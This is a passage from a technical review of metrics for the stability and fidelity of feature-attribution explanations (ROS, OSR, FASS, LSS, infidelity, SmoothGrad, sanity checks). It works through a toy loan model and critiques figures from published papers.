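The opposite problem comes from the scale of the logits. Multiplying the loan model's logit by 10 leaves every decision unchanged, since only the sign of h matters, but the logit now rises by 2.1 from a to b instead of 0.21. The gradient still changes by 10%, so its ROS falls from 0.48 to 0.048 even though the explanation is no more stable. Only the model's confidence has increased, with a's probability of approval rising from 62% to over 99% if the logit goes through the usual sigmoid function.

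This doesn't affect a comparison of two explainers on the same model unless the floor applies, because both ratios shrink by the same factor. But ROS can't be compared between models whose logits have different scales. With several classes, adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the decision, but ROS counts it as a change in the output.

Using a percentage change in the logit would remove the dependence on scale, but it would inflate changes near the decision boundary, where the logit is close to zero. The rise of 0.21 from a to b is 42% of a's logit. For an applicant with a logit of 0.01, the same rise would be 2,100%, which would make the ratio of explanation change to output change tiny.

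### Comparing only inputs with similar outputs

Another option is to leave the output out of the formula and compare attributions only where the output hasn't changed much. Kiourti and colleagues do this with output similarity-based robustness (OSR), the average distance between g(x) and g(x′) over inputs x′ that are within a distance ρ of x and whose logit for the predicted class is within δ of x's.

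To find such inputs, they train a generative adversarial network for each image, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The "real" images are about 1,500 copies of the original, and an extra term in the training objective controls the logit. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small colour photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

OSR is meant to give scores that don't depend on how well the model was trained, so the experiments tested each explainer on an accurate model and on a deliberately undertrained one. On small colour photographs, the two models had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An earlier sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for the accurate model but fourth for the undertrained one, while OSR ranked the explainers in the same order for both. A consistent order can still favour the wrong explainer,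 since SmoothGrad came second on OSR but had the lowest fidelity of all.

The experiments set δ to 5, which is a loose threshold for similar outputs. If the other logits stay the same, raising one logit by 5 multiplies the odds of that class by about 150. The meaning of δ also depends on the logit scale, as ROS does. Similar outputs don't guarantee similar behaviour either. Applicants a and d have identical logits, so OSR would count the correct change in integrated gradients between them as a lack of robustness.

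*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, which tests explanations of a model's uncertainty, shows that an unreliable explainer can still get a good stability score when the output is held nearly fixed. On wine-quality data, SHAP had the best (lowest) RIS by far, between 4.5 and 4.9, while integrated gradients, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation scored between 24 and 46. Yet repeated runs of the SHAP-based attribution on the same input had a rank correlation close to zero.

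The largest test of this approach is *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS; Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026), which covers about 70,000 images from three datasets, four image networks and four explainers. Each image undergoes five changes: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, extra brightness, random noise and JPEG compression. FASS scores a pair of images only if the network's top class is the same for both, and it reports the share of pairs that pass, called retention. Agarwal and colleagues' formulas already had the same-class condition, but FASS also reports how many pairs that condition excludes.

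Filtering discards most of the image pairs. Average retention was 34.5% for noise and 30.9% for rotation, but only 1.0% for compression, 0.8% for brightness and 0.1% for shifts. A stability score based on one pair in a thousand describes a small and probably unusual group of images. Retention was low partly because the researchers used networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without fine-tuning them for the other two datasets, so many of the predictions were likely to be fragile from the start.

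The retention figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet across all five changes. But the highest retention for any network and dataset was 88.1% for rotation, 0.6% for shifts, 9.0% for brightness, 94.4% for noise and 11.7% for compression. Even if ImageNet had matched these maximums, its average would be 40.8%. The paper also gives 553 pairs as the size of the smallest retained group, which is impossible if some groups had a retention of 0.0%, as it reports elsewhere.

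For the pairs that pass, FASS averages three similarity scores. The first compares the spatial structure of the two attribution maps, the second is a rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the third is the overlap between the 100 highest-scoring entries. On ImageNet, the results were:

| Explainer | Structure | Ranking | Top-100 overlap | FASS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
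| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

GradientSHAP approximates SHAP values using gradients. Grad-CAM weights the activations of a late layer, which gives a coarse 7 by 7 map that the suite enlarges to image size. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that this coarse grid absorbs small changes. Each cell is 32 pixels across, so a 20-pixel shift moves an object by less than one cell.

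The separate scores are more informative than the average. LIME's ranking is about as stable as that of integrated gradients, but its spatial structure is much less stable. Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP are least stable in their set of top entries, which changes almost completely.

Rotating or shifting an image can lower the FASS score of a faithful attribution even when the same-class condition is met, because FASS compares the two maps pixel by pixel without realigning them. If a dog moves 20 pixels to the right, a faithful attribution should move with it, and the score would drop. This may partly explain the finding that rotation makes attributions less stable than noise does.

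### Checking whether the attribution accounts for the output change

Local surrogate stability (LSS) brings the output in without dividing by it. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, start from the principle that explanations should be similar when the model's behaviour is similar. They treat the attribution at x as a set of slopes and use it to build a linear model of the logit:

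E_x(y) = h(x) + g(x) · (y − x)

Here y is any input near x, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A neighbour x′ has a linear model of its own. LSS compares their predictions at the midpoint m between x and x′:

LSS(x) = max |E_x(m) − E_x′(m)| / ‖x′ − x‖, over nearby x′

Writing out the two predictions shows what this measures. The difference inside the bars equals

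½ (g(x) + g(x′)) · (x′ − x) − (h(x′) − h(x))

The first part is the logit change predicted by the average of the two attributions, and the second part is the actual change. LSS is therefore a prediction error divided by a distance, which makes it closer to a fidelity measure than to a stability measure. This fits the experiments, where LSS gave exactly the same ranking of seven ordinary explainers as two measures of how well the linear model predicts nearby outputs.

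From a to b, the gradient's average income slope is 2.1 and income rises by 0.1, so the predicted change is 0.21, which matches the actual change exactly. The LSS for this pair is therefore 0, although the gradient's ordinary stability ratio is 2. The LSS from a to d is also 0, so the measure still works where the output is flat. However, LSS favours explainers that report slopes. Integrated gradients reports contributed amounts, and using these as slopes predicts a change of only 0.11 from a to b, so its LSS for that pair is about 1.

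Xu-Darme and colleagues tested LSS on 50 photographs, with 50 perturbed copies of each. They included a trivial explainer called Fake-CAM, which gives almost every pixel the same score whatever the image. Its local Lipschitz estimate was a perfect 0.00. With random perturbations, however, its LSS was 3.70, while none of the other eight explainers scored above 0.61. Fake-CAM does badly partly because its scores are large. If its scores were all zero, its LSS would be the change in the model's output per unit of distance, which is tiny when random noise barely affects the logit.

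In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) applied the local Lipschitz estimate and LSS to seven explainers for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the local Lipschitz estimates ranged from 1.76 to 13.5. LSS was between 0.0019 and 0.0021 for six of the explainers and 0.005 for Grad-CAM. The LSS values may be so similar because the change in the model's own output dominates the numerator, which would make LSS nearly the same for every explainer. Ayyar and colleagues don't test this possibility.

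Sensitivity consistency compares the features that matter to the prediction with those that matter to the explanation. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, presented at the WACV computer-vision conference in 2025, Tan divides each image into 15 to 20 patches and hides random combinations of them 5,000 times, recording each time how much the model's confidence changes and how similar the new attribution is to the original. Tan then estimates how strongly each patch affects the prediction and the attribution. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of estimates.

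A score of 1 means that the patches that most affect the prediction also most affect the attribution. A random explanation scores about 0. On handwritten digits, every explainer except Grad-CAM averaged above 0.6. On small colour photographs, the scores dropped sharply. DeepLift, which compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input, still reached 0.351, but layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.609 to −0.012.

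Tan also asked 21 people to rate explanations of ImageNet photographs. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM did relatively well on both the ratings and the score. This agreement is weak evidence that the score is right, because people can prefer an explanation that looks plausible but doesn't reflect the model.

Because the score is a rank correlation, it avoids dividing by a small output change. It also ignores the size of changes, so an attribution could change ten times too much and still score 1 if it responded to the right patches. Hiding patches creates images unlike anything in the training data, which Tan lists as a limitation. In these experiments, the procedure hid about 80% of the image at a time.

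### A lower bound for attributions that add up

For explainers that satisfy completeness, there is a limit to how little the attribution can change. The following bound is a short derivation from the definition of completeness and isn't taken from any of the papers above.

With a fixed baseline x₀, completeness means that the entries of g(x) add up to h(x) − h(x₀), and the entries of g(x′) add up to h(x′) − h(x₀). Subtracting one from the other removes the baseline:

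Σ (g_i(x′) − g_i(x)) = h(x′) − h(x)

The total size of several changes, ignoring their signs, is at least the size of their sum. So whenever the output changes,

Σ |g_i(x′) − g_i(x)| / |h(x′) − h(x)| ≥ 1

The numerator is the L1 change in the attribution, the sum of the absolute changes in its entries. If the ratio is below 1, the change in the attribution does not account for all of the change in the output.

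From a to b, integrated gradients changes by 0.21 in total and so does the logit, which gives a ratio of 1. The ratio is higher when attribution entries move in opposite directions. If income rises to 1.1 and debt to 0.6, the logit rises by only 0.11, but income's attribution rises by 0.21 and debt's falls by 0.1. The ratio is then 0.31 / 0.11, or about 2.8, even though nothing is wrong with the attribution. From a to d the output doesn't change, so the ratio is undefined.

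The bound applies to integrated gradients and to SHAP with a fixed average prediction as its baseline. It also applies to layer-wise relevance propagation when that method obeys conservation, another name for completeness. In each case, the two attributions being compared have to explain the same logit. The bound doesn't apply to the gradient, whose entries aren't meant to add up to the output, so the gradient's ratio of 0.2 / 0.21, or 0.95, from a to b isn't a sign of an error.

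Numerical approximation weakens the bound slightly. Software usually computes integrated gradients with a finite number of steps, so the sum of the entries may be off by up to e. The ratio can then be as low as 1 − 2e / |h(x′) − h(x)|, which matters most when the output has barely changed.

The choice of distance matters more. With Euclidean distance, the lower limit is 1 divided by the square root of the number of features, or about 0.003 for a 224 by 224 colour image. ROS has no such limit, because its numerator is a percentage change. When the loan model's logit is multiplied by 10, the ROS of integrated gradients from a to b falls from 1 to 0.1. The L1 ratio stays at 1 because the attribution and the output both grow tenfold.

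Myana and colleagues' explainer, entropy-regularized integrated gradients (ERIG), shows how an attribution can change without the output changing. ERIG follows a path from the baseline to the input and divides each small change in the output among the features, using weights that add up to 1, so completeness holds automatically. When the input changes, the part of the attribution's change that comes from the model's response adds up to the change in the output. The part that comes from the shifting weights adds up to zero, since it only moves credit between features.

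ERIG's temperature setting controls how evenly it spreads the credit. At a very high temperature, the weights are almost equal and hardly shift. On the loan model with a zero baseline, the attribution would then be close to (0.25, 0.25) for a and (0.355, 0.355) for b. Its entries still add up to the logit, and its L1 ratio is 1, the lowest that completeness allows. But debt gets half the credit for the increase, although only income changed.

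## Ways to get a low ratio without explaining anything

An explainer that returns the same attribution for every input gets a perfect stability score, whatever the model does. The proof takes two lines. Let g(x) = c for every input x, where c is a fixed vector with no zero entries. Then:

g(x′) − g(x) = c − c = 0, so max-sensitivity is 0.

0 / (any positive number) = 0, so every stability ratio is 0.

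The second line covers the local Lipschitz estimate, RIS, RRS and ROS. The radius and the search method make no difference. Average sensitivity is also 0, and ERI-S is 1. Zero entries in c would make only RIS, RRS and ROS undefined, because they divide by the entries of the attribution.

Yeh and colleagues call this optimum "a vacuous constant explanation". Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, 2019) note that an explainer is perfectly stable if it gives the same explanation everywhere, however wrong that explanation is. They add that a high ratio doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw in the explainer, since two neighbouring inputs may be close to different parts of the decision boundary.

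*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* tests a constant explainer with ERI-T, a version of ERI-S that compares attributions at consecutive time steps instead of before and after noise. It also measures usefulness by training a linear model on each explainer's top features and recording R², the share of the target's variation that the model accounts for.

| Explainer | Drift over time | ERI-T | R² |
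|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3.87 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Label only | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Mean attribution | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Constant | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The stability score is worst for the most useful explainer and perfect for the useless one. The paper concludes that stability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. These figures make it doubtful that stability is even necessary, since gradient times input did well with an ERI-T of 0.21.

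The same paper reports zero drift on every test for MCIR, a method based on statistical dependence, and describes it as responsive to both the input and the model. Those claims are hard to reconcile. Gaussian noise can move an input anywhere, so the average drift at even one input can be exactly zero only if almost every other input gets the same attribution, which would make the explainer constant for all practical purposes.

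Random attributions also did well on ERI-T. On the brain recordings, their drift over time was 0.0042, compared with 0.0121 for SHAP and 0.0236 for integrated gradients. If they were redrawn at each time step, they should have drifted about as much as they did in the noise test, where the drift was 7.07, so the benchmark probably generated or compared them differently in the two tests.

### Rescaling, shifting, rounding and copying

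A change of units can lower any measure that doesn't use percentages. Dividing the gradient by 100 gives (0.02, −0.01) at applicant a and (0.022, −0.01) at applicant b. The ratio of attribution change to input change falls from 2 to 0.02, and max-sensitivity falls from 0.2 to 0.002. RIS is still 1, because the income entry still rises by 10%. RRS and ROS have the same numerator as RIS, so they don't change either.

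Adding 100 to every entry has the opposite effect. The gradient becomes (102, 99) at a and (102.2, 99) at b. The difference is still 0.2, so the input ratio and max-sensitivity stay the same. But 0.2 is about 0.2% of 102, so RIS falls from 1 to about 0.02. Cosine distance falls by a factor of about 1,400, because the two vectors now point in almost the same direction.

Income still ranks above debt after the shift, so a user who sees only the ranking would not notice the change. But a debt score of 99 would mislead anyone who sees the numbers into thinking that more debt helps the application. Shifting can also change which feature has the larger absolute score. Integrated gradients gives applicant c an attribution of (1, −1.2), and adding 100 to both entries turns it into (101, 98.8), so the feature with the larger absolute score changes from debt to income.

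Adding 100 to each component of the gradient and then dividing by 100 gives a low score on both types of measure. The gradient becomes (1.02, 0.99) at a and (1.022, 0.99) at b, so the input ratio and RIS are both about 0.02.

Rounding lowers the scores by hiding small changes. Rounded to whole numbers, the gradient is (2, −1) everywhere within 0.1 of a, so every ratio there is 0. This attribution is still fairly accurate, but it jumps when income passes 1.25, and the ratio between incomes of 1.249 and 1.251 is 500. An evaluation with no test inputs near 1.25 would miss the jump.

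An explainer can also ignore the model and return the input. The attribution then changes exactly as much as the input, so the input ratio and RIS are both 1. This is half the gradient's input ratio and matches the value near 1 that Agarwal and colleagues recommend.

The last column of this table gives the LSS between a and b, which compares the change in the logit that the attributions predict with the actual change:

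| Attribution | Input ratio | Max-sensitivity | RIS | LSS, a to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Gradient divided by 100 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Gradient plus 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 100 |
| Gradient plus 100, then divided by 100 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| Gradient rounded to whole numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Copy of the input | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.05 |

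Only LSS separates the gradient from all the modified versions, and it gives the rounded gradient the small penalty it deserves.

For explainers that satisfy completeness, the L1 change in the attribution divided by the change in the logit should be at least 1. Dividing integrated gradients by 100 lowers this ratio from 1 to 0.01 between a and b, so the rescaling is detectable. Adding 100 to each attribution leaves the ratio at 1, because the constant cancels out. Detecting this shift requires checking the sum of the attributions, which is 200.5 at a instead of 0.5.

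Averaging an attribution over a very wide neighbourhood, or spreading the credit evenly over all features, can also push it towards a constant.

### Methods that barely depend on the model

Some published explainers also depend surprisingly little on the model they are supposed to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in two ways. In one test, they replaced an image network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the attributions before and after. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its attributions with those of a network trained on the real labels. An attribution that reflects what the model has learned should differ in both comparisons.

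The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Similarly, when Yeh and colleagues randomised only the last layer of a network, the rank correlation between the old and new integrated gradients attributions was 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without them.

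Dropping the signs of attributions can hide a large change in the model. It can also improve a stability score, because taking absolute values never increases the distance between two of them and sometimes reduces it.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that the maps from several related methods barely depend on the class being explained. One of these methods is a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes back only positive contributions. For one photograph, its maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Across 200 ImageNet photographs, the affected methods' maps for the true class and a random class had a structural similarity close to 1, where 1 means identical. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

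This happens because the method multiplies the relevance scores at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Under fairly mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every starting vector in the same direction. The starting vector determines which class the map explains, so the class ends up affecting only the map's overall scale, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference too.

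This can happen within a few layers. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the matching unit below and one third to the other. Whichever unit starts with all the relevance, the matching unit five layers down receives only 50.2% of it, and the other receives 49.8%. Of the methods that modify backpropagation rules, only DeepLift, which lets positive and negative contributions mix, passed the tests.

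Stability ratios can't show whether an attribution map depends on the class it explains, because they keep the model and the class fixed and change only the input. A map can be almost the same for cat and dog and still change from one photograph to the next, so its ratio need not be near zero.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers an explanation for why such maps still look sensible when the weights are random. Zheng and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough hidden units, guided backpropagation and related methods approximately return the input itself, apart from its scale, as the copying explainer in the table does. They argue that the same alignment with the input occurs in deeper, trained networks, though the proof doesn't cover these. In their view, the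 maps show which input information the model uses and shouldn't be read as scores for each pixel.

Later work has also weakened parts of the original case against guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the method's maps identical when early layers changed, although they confirmed that the method ignores the last layer. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test's outcome also depends on the task. If an image contains only one object, a trained and an untrained network may both produce maps of that object because there is little else to highlight. When the test instead used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed failed sanity checks as a typical weakness of methods with modified backpropagation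 rules.

### Zero attributions in a 2026 audit

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, found uninformative attributions when they tested SHAP and LIME on models that predict chronic malnutrition in Madagascar. The dataset was small, with 253 records and 83 features. It had four levels of severity, one of which had only three records. The three main classifiers were a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. On test data, all three had an AUC, a measure of how well a model separates classes, above 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

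The audit added random noise to each input ten times. It rescaled the attributions so that their entries summed to 1, measured how much they differed, and subtracted the average difference from 1 to get a robustness score. For some inputs to XGBoost, SHAP gave all 83 features a score of zero. Zeros can't be rescaled to sum to 1, so Ralinirina and colleagues added 0.0000000001 to every entry.

They describe the effect of this correction as negligible, which is true for ordinary attributions but not for all-zero ones, which become 1/83 for every feature, whatever the input. If the attributions before and after the noise are both all zero, they match exactly and the comparison gets the maximum score. SHAP on XGBoost had the highest robustness in the audit, 0.978, compared with 0.658 for LIME on the same model. Only some of the SHAP attributions were zero, so the zeros may account for only part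 of that score.

Ralinirina and colleagues interpret the zeros as a sign that no feature matters when the model is already certain. But SHAP's entries must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average prediction, so they can all be zero only if those two values are equal, which would be unusual for a confident prediction. A numerical or software problem is at least as likely.

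The audit's fidelity score has a more serious problem. It replaces the top k features with their averages and computes

F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

where f is the model's output. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The paper interprets a score near 1 as evidence that the top features matter to the model. The formula gives the reverse, since F_k is 1 when removing them changes nothing. LIME's score of 0.984 for the top three features on the neural network means that removing them changed the output by only 1.6% on average.

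The audit averages robustness and fidelity into a "Trust Score". Suppose XGBoost ignores at least 41 of the features, and an explainer always ranks those 41 first. The explainer's robustness would be 1 because its ranking never changes. Its fidelity would be 1 at four of the audit's five values of k and about 0.62 at the fifth, where nearly everything is removed. Its Trust Score would be about 0.96, while the highest in the paper is 0.871. A combined score therefore doesn't protect against a constant explainer if the fidelity part has the wrong sign.

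XGBoost's fidelity was also about 0.620 for both explainers, whether the audit removed 3 features or 82. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence and conclude that the score no longer distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. XGBoost may instead rely on very few features, which both explainers rank in the top three. Removing more features would then make no further difference, and the flat result would be evidence in favour of the explainers.

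### When a constant attribution is correct

Suppose the lender switches to a linear model, h = 2·x1 − x2 − 1. Applicants a and c get the same logits as before, 0.5 and −0.2, and b gets 0.70 instead of 0.71. The gradient is now (2, −1) for every applicant, so all its stability ratios are 0. These ratios are correct, because an extra unit of income adds 2 to the logit at any income.

Adebayo and colleagues show the same for linear models in general. If the output is w·x, the gradient and SmoothGrad both equal w at every input. Integrated gradients varies with the input because it multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from the baseline. (The formula printed in the paper is half this product, which would violate completeness.) For the lender's linear model, the ratio between a and b is 0 for the gradient and 2 for integrated gradients, although both attributions are correct.

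Now suppose an explainer returns (2, −1) for every applicant under the original model, x1² − x2. This is the correct gradient only when income is 1, so it predicts the logit poorly for applicants with much higher or lower incomes. The ratio is 0 for both models, so we can't tell from constancy alone whether an explainer is at fault. We can check by comparing its predictions with the model's outputs.

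Changing the model's weights is another useful test. If the lender raised the income weight in the linear model from 2 to 4, the gradient would become (4, −1), but an explainer that always returns (2, −1) would not change. Passing this test isn't enough, because the average gradient over all applicants would also change with the weights, but it would still give everyone the same explanation under the original model.

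### Fidelity and stability can't replace each other

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) proved in *φ-Table* that neither high fidelity nor stability guarantees the other. Their method summarises a whole model instead of explaining single predictions. It selects the features with the largest average SHAP scores and fits a linear model to the original model's output. Fidelity is the share of the output's variance that the linear model reproduces, and stability is how little its coefficients change when the data change slightly.

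Fidelity can be perfect without stability, for example when a model's output is X1 + X2 and the two features are strongly correlated. Suppose both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99. The linear model's coefficients are (1, 1), its fidelity is 1, and each feature's covariance with the output is 1.99. If those covariances shift to 2.00 and 1.98, the coefficients become (2, 0), which attributes the output entirely to X1. The correlation magnifies this kind of change by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the factor grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

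The reverse, a stable attribution with low fidelity, can occur with only one feature. Let X follow a standard normal distribution, and let the output be X + 5(X² − 1). The best linear coefficient is 1, and small changes in the covariance barely affect it. But the linear fit misses the quadratic term, which accounts for most of the variance, so fidelity is only 1/51, about 2%.

Kim and colleagues also measured fidelity and stability for random forests on seven real datasets, resampling the data to see how much the coefficients changed. The best possible value for each measure is 1. On California house prices, fidelity was 0.78 and stability was 0.64. On bicycle rentals, fidelity was only 0.40, but stability was 0.89.

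These results concern the coefficients of a global summary, so they don't directly apply to the stability ratios of attributions for single inputs. But stability and accuracy are separate for those attributions too. The constant attribution (1, 1) has a ratio of 0 but predicts the loan model badly. The gradient of x + 0.001·sin(1000x) is exactly right at every point, but its ratio can be close to 1,000.

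Forcing the ratio below a fixed limit makes an explanation less responsive to every small change in the input, including changes that alter the prediction. Subhash and colleagues therefore recommend maximising stability only among explanations that are already faithful enough.

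## When smoothing an explanation helps and when it erases information

The usual way to stabilise an attribution is to average it over inputs close to the original:

smoothed g(x) = the expected value of g(x + noise)

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and g is the gradient, this is SmoothGrad. σ controls the amount of smoothing, and σ = 0 leaves the gradient unchanged. If the model's output is bounded, the smoothed gradient shrinks towards zero at every input as σ grows, so it increasingly resembles a constant attribution.

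Yeh and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad is also the ordinary gradient of a second model, whose output is the original model's output averaged over the same noise. SmoothGrad describes that second model exactly, but how well it describes the original depends on how much the averaging changed the model's output. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) calls the distortion from explaining a smoother model in place of the original an "explanation gap" and measures it for several explainers.

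### Infidelity

To find out whether smoothing has cost anything, we need a score for accuracy. Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity:

infidelity(x) = the expected value of (I · g(x) − (h(x) − h(x − I)))²

The formula subtracts a random perturbation I from the input. I · g(x) is the logit change predicted by the attribution, and h(x) − h(x − I) is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

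In the loan model, suppose the perturbation I removes 0.1 from either the income or the debt of applicant a, with equal probability. Removing it from income lowers the logit by 0.19, and the gradient predicts 0.2. Removing it from debt raises the logit by 0.1, exactly as the gradient predicts. The gradient's infidelity is 0.00005. An explainer that always returns (1, 1) has an infidelity of 0.024, slightly worse than the 0.023 of an all-zero attribution.

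Which explainer has the lowest infidelity depends on the perturbations. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient is best for tiny changes to one feature at a time. Occlusion is best when the perturbations set one feature at a time to zero, and Shapley values are best when they remove random groups of features with suitable probabilities. If an attribution reports amounts instead of slopes, each entry must first be divided by the feature's distance from its baseline. An infidelity score therefore means little without a description of the perturbations used.

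Other fidelity measures can lead to the opposite conclusion about smoothing. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), many of them reduce under certain settings to gradient matching, which measures how far the attribution is from the raw gradient. By that measure, the raw gradient is perfect and any smoothing that changes it reduces fidelity. But the function x + 0.001·sin(1000x) is almost a straight line, while its gradient swings between 0 and 2. With σ = 0.01, SmoothGrad returns almost exactly 1 everywhere, which is an error of up to 1 under gradient matching. Yet a slope of 1 predicts the effect of changing x by 0.1 to within 0.002, whereas the raw gradient's prediction can be wrong by about 0.1.

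### When smoothing lowers both scores

Yeh and colleagues proved two theorems about smoothing, one of which bounds max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution within a given radius of an input. At any input, the smoothed attribution's max-sensitivity is at most the average of the original's max-sensitivity over the surrounding inputs. If the original attribution jumps only in a few places, averaging spreads each jump out.

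The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement at every input. In the one-feature model, the gradient drops from 1 to 0 when the feature reaches 1. Averaging the gradient over a window extending 0.6 to each side reduces max-sensitivity for a radius of 0.1 from 1 to 0.083 at an input of 1.05. At 1.5, where the raw gradient is constant within that radius, averaging raises max-sensitivity from 0 to 0.083. In the loan model, smoothing doesn't change max-sensitivity because SmoothGrad and the gradient are identical.

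The other theorem concerns infidelity:

infidelity of the smoothed attribution at x ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original near x

C₁ measures how much the model's response to a perturbation varies across the neighbourhood, relative to the size of the attribution's errors. It is small when the model responds similarly throughout the neighbourhood but the attribution varies widely. C₂ measures how well those errors cancel. It is the average over perturbations of the squared mean error, divided by the mean squared error. It equals 1 if the errors never vary across the neighbourhood, and approaches 0 if positive and negative errors offset each other.

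The theorem guarantees that smoothing gives lower infidelity than the neighbourhood's average only if C₂ is below 1 − 2√C₁. For example, if C₁ is 0.01, C₂ must be below 0.8. The paper states the theorem's condition as C₁ ≤ 1/√2 (about 0.71), which is too weak. Once C₁ exceeds 1/4, the bound is negative, but infidelity is an average squared error and can't be negative. The proof works for C₁ below 1/4.

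An example from the same paper loosely meets both conditions. Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two features whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow diagonal strips. At the point (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which implies that the second feature has no effect. But raising that feature by 4 raises the output by 2. Averaged over a wide region, the gradient is about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2 and hardly changes from point to point.

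A further result in the paper explains why an overly sensitive attribution is likely to be inaccurate. If an attribution's predicted changes vary much more between neighbouring inputs than the model's output does, some of those predictions must be wrong. Smoothing can then remove an error, but there may be none to remove if the model itself responds differently across the neighbourhood.

### The measured gains

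Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on 50 images from each of three datasets. They averaged the attributions for 200 noisy copies of each image, with each pixel moved by up to 0.2, and measured max-sensitivity to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They also rescaled every attribution to the same length before measuring sensitivity, so dividing the scores by 100 would not have lowered the result.

| Attribution and images | Max-sensitivity, before and after | Infidelity, before and after |
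|---|---|---|
| Gradient, handwritten digits | 0.86, 0.23 | 4.12, 1.84 |
| Integrated gradients, handwritten digits | 0.77, 0.22 | 2.75, 1.52 |
| Gradient times input, small colour photographs | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| Integrated gradients, small colour photographs | 1.08, 0.90 | 16.03, 15.90 |
| Gradient times input, ImageNet | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, ImageNet | 0.93, 0.48 | 0.24, 0.23 |

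The rows for the digits use integrated gradients without the final multiplication by the input. Smoothing more than halved the gradient's infidelity on the digits. On ImageNet, it roughly halved max-sensitivity but barely changed infidelity, so the gain was mostly in stability.

Minimising infidelity directly lowered it much more than smoothing did. An attribution fitted to predict the effect of removing square patches had an infidelity of 2.27 on the small photographs and 0.04 on ImageNet. On ImageNet it was the most accurate explainer tested, as measured by infidelity, but also the least stable, with a max-sensitivity of 1.33.

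Smoothing may also help users only slightly. In a small study, Yeh and colleagues trained one model to rely on pictures and another to rely on captions, then asked 16 people to tell from an attribution which input a model relied on. SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. With 32 answers per explainer, that is a difference of one answer. Accuracy was 88% with an attribution whose infidelity was 0.00.

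Retraining the model is another option. Yeh and colleagues found that, on digits, training a network to resist adversarial perturbations lowered max-sensitivity and infidelity for every explainer they tested. The gradient's infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36. Some of that drop may occur because the retrained model's output changes less, which tends to make the errors smaller. Retraining also produces a different model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain the original one.

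### How noise width limits the rate of change

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME draws normally distributed samples around the input and fits an ordinary linear model to the outputs, without distance weights or a complexity penalty. With unlimited samples and the same noise, the two methods return the same attribution. Each feature's attribution is its covariance with the output, divided by σ². In the loan model, the covariance between income and its square is 2·x1·σ², and dividing by σ² gives the slope, 2·x1.

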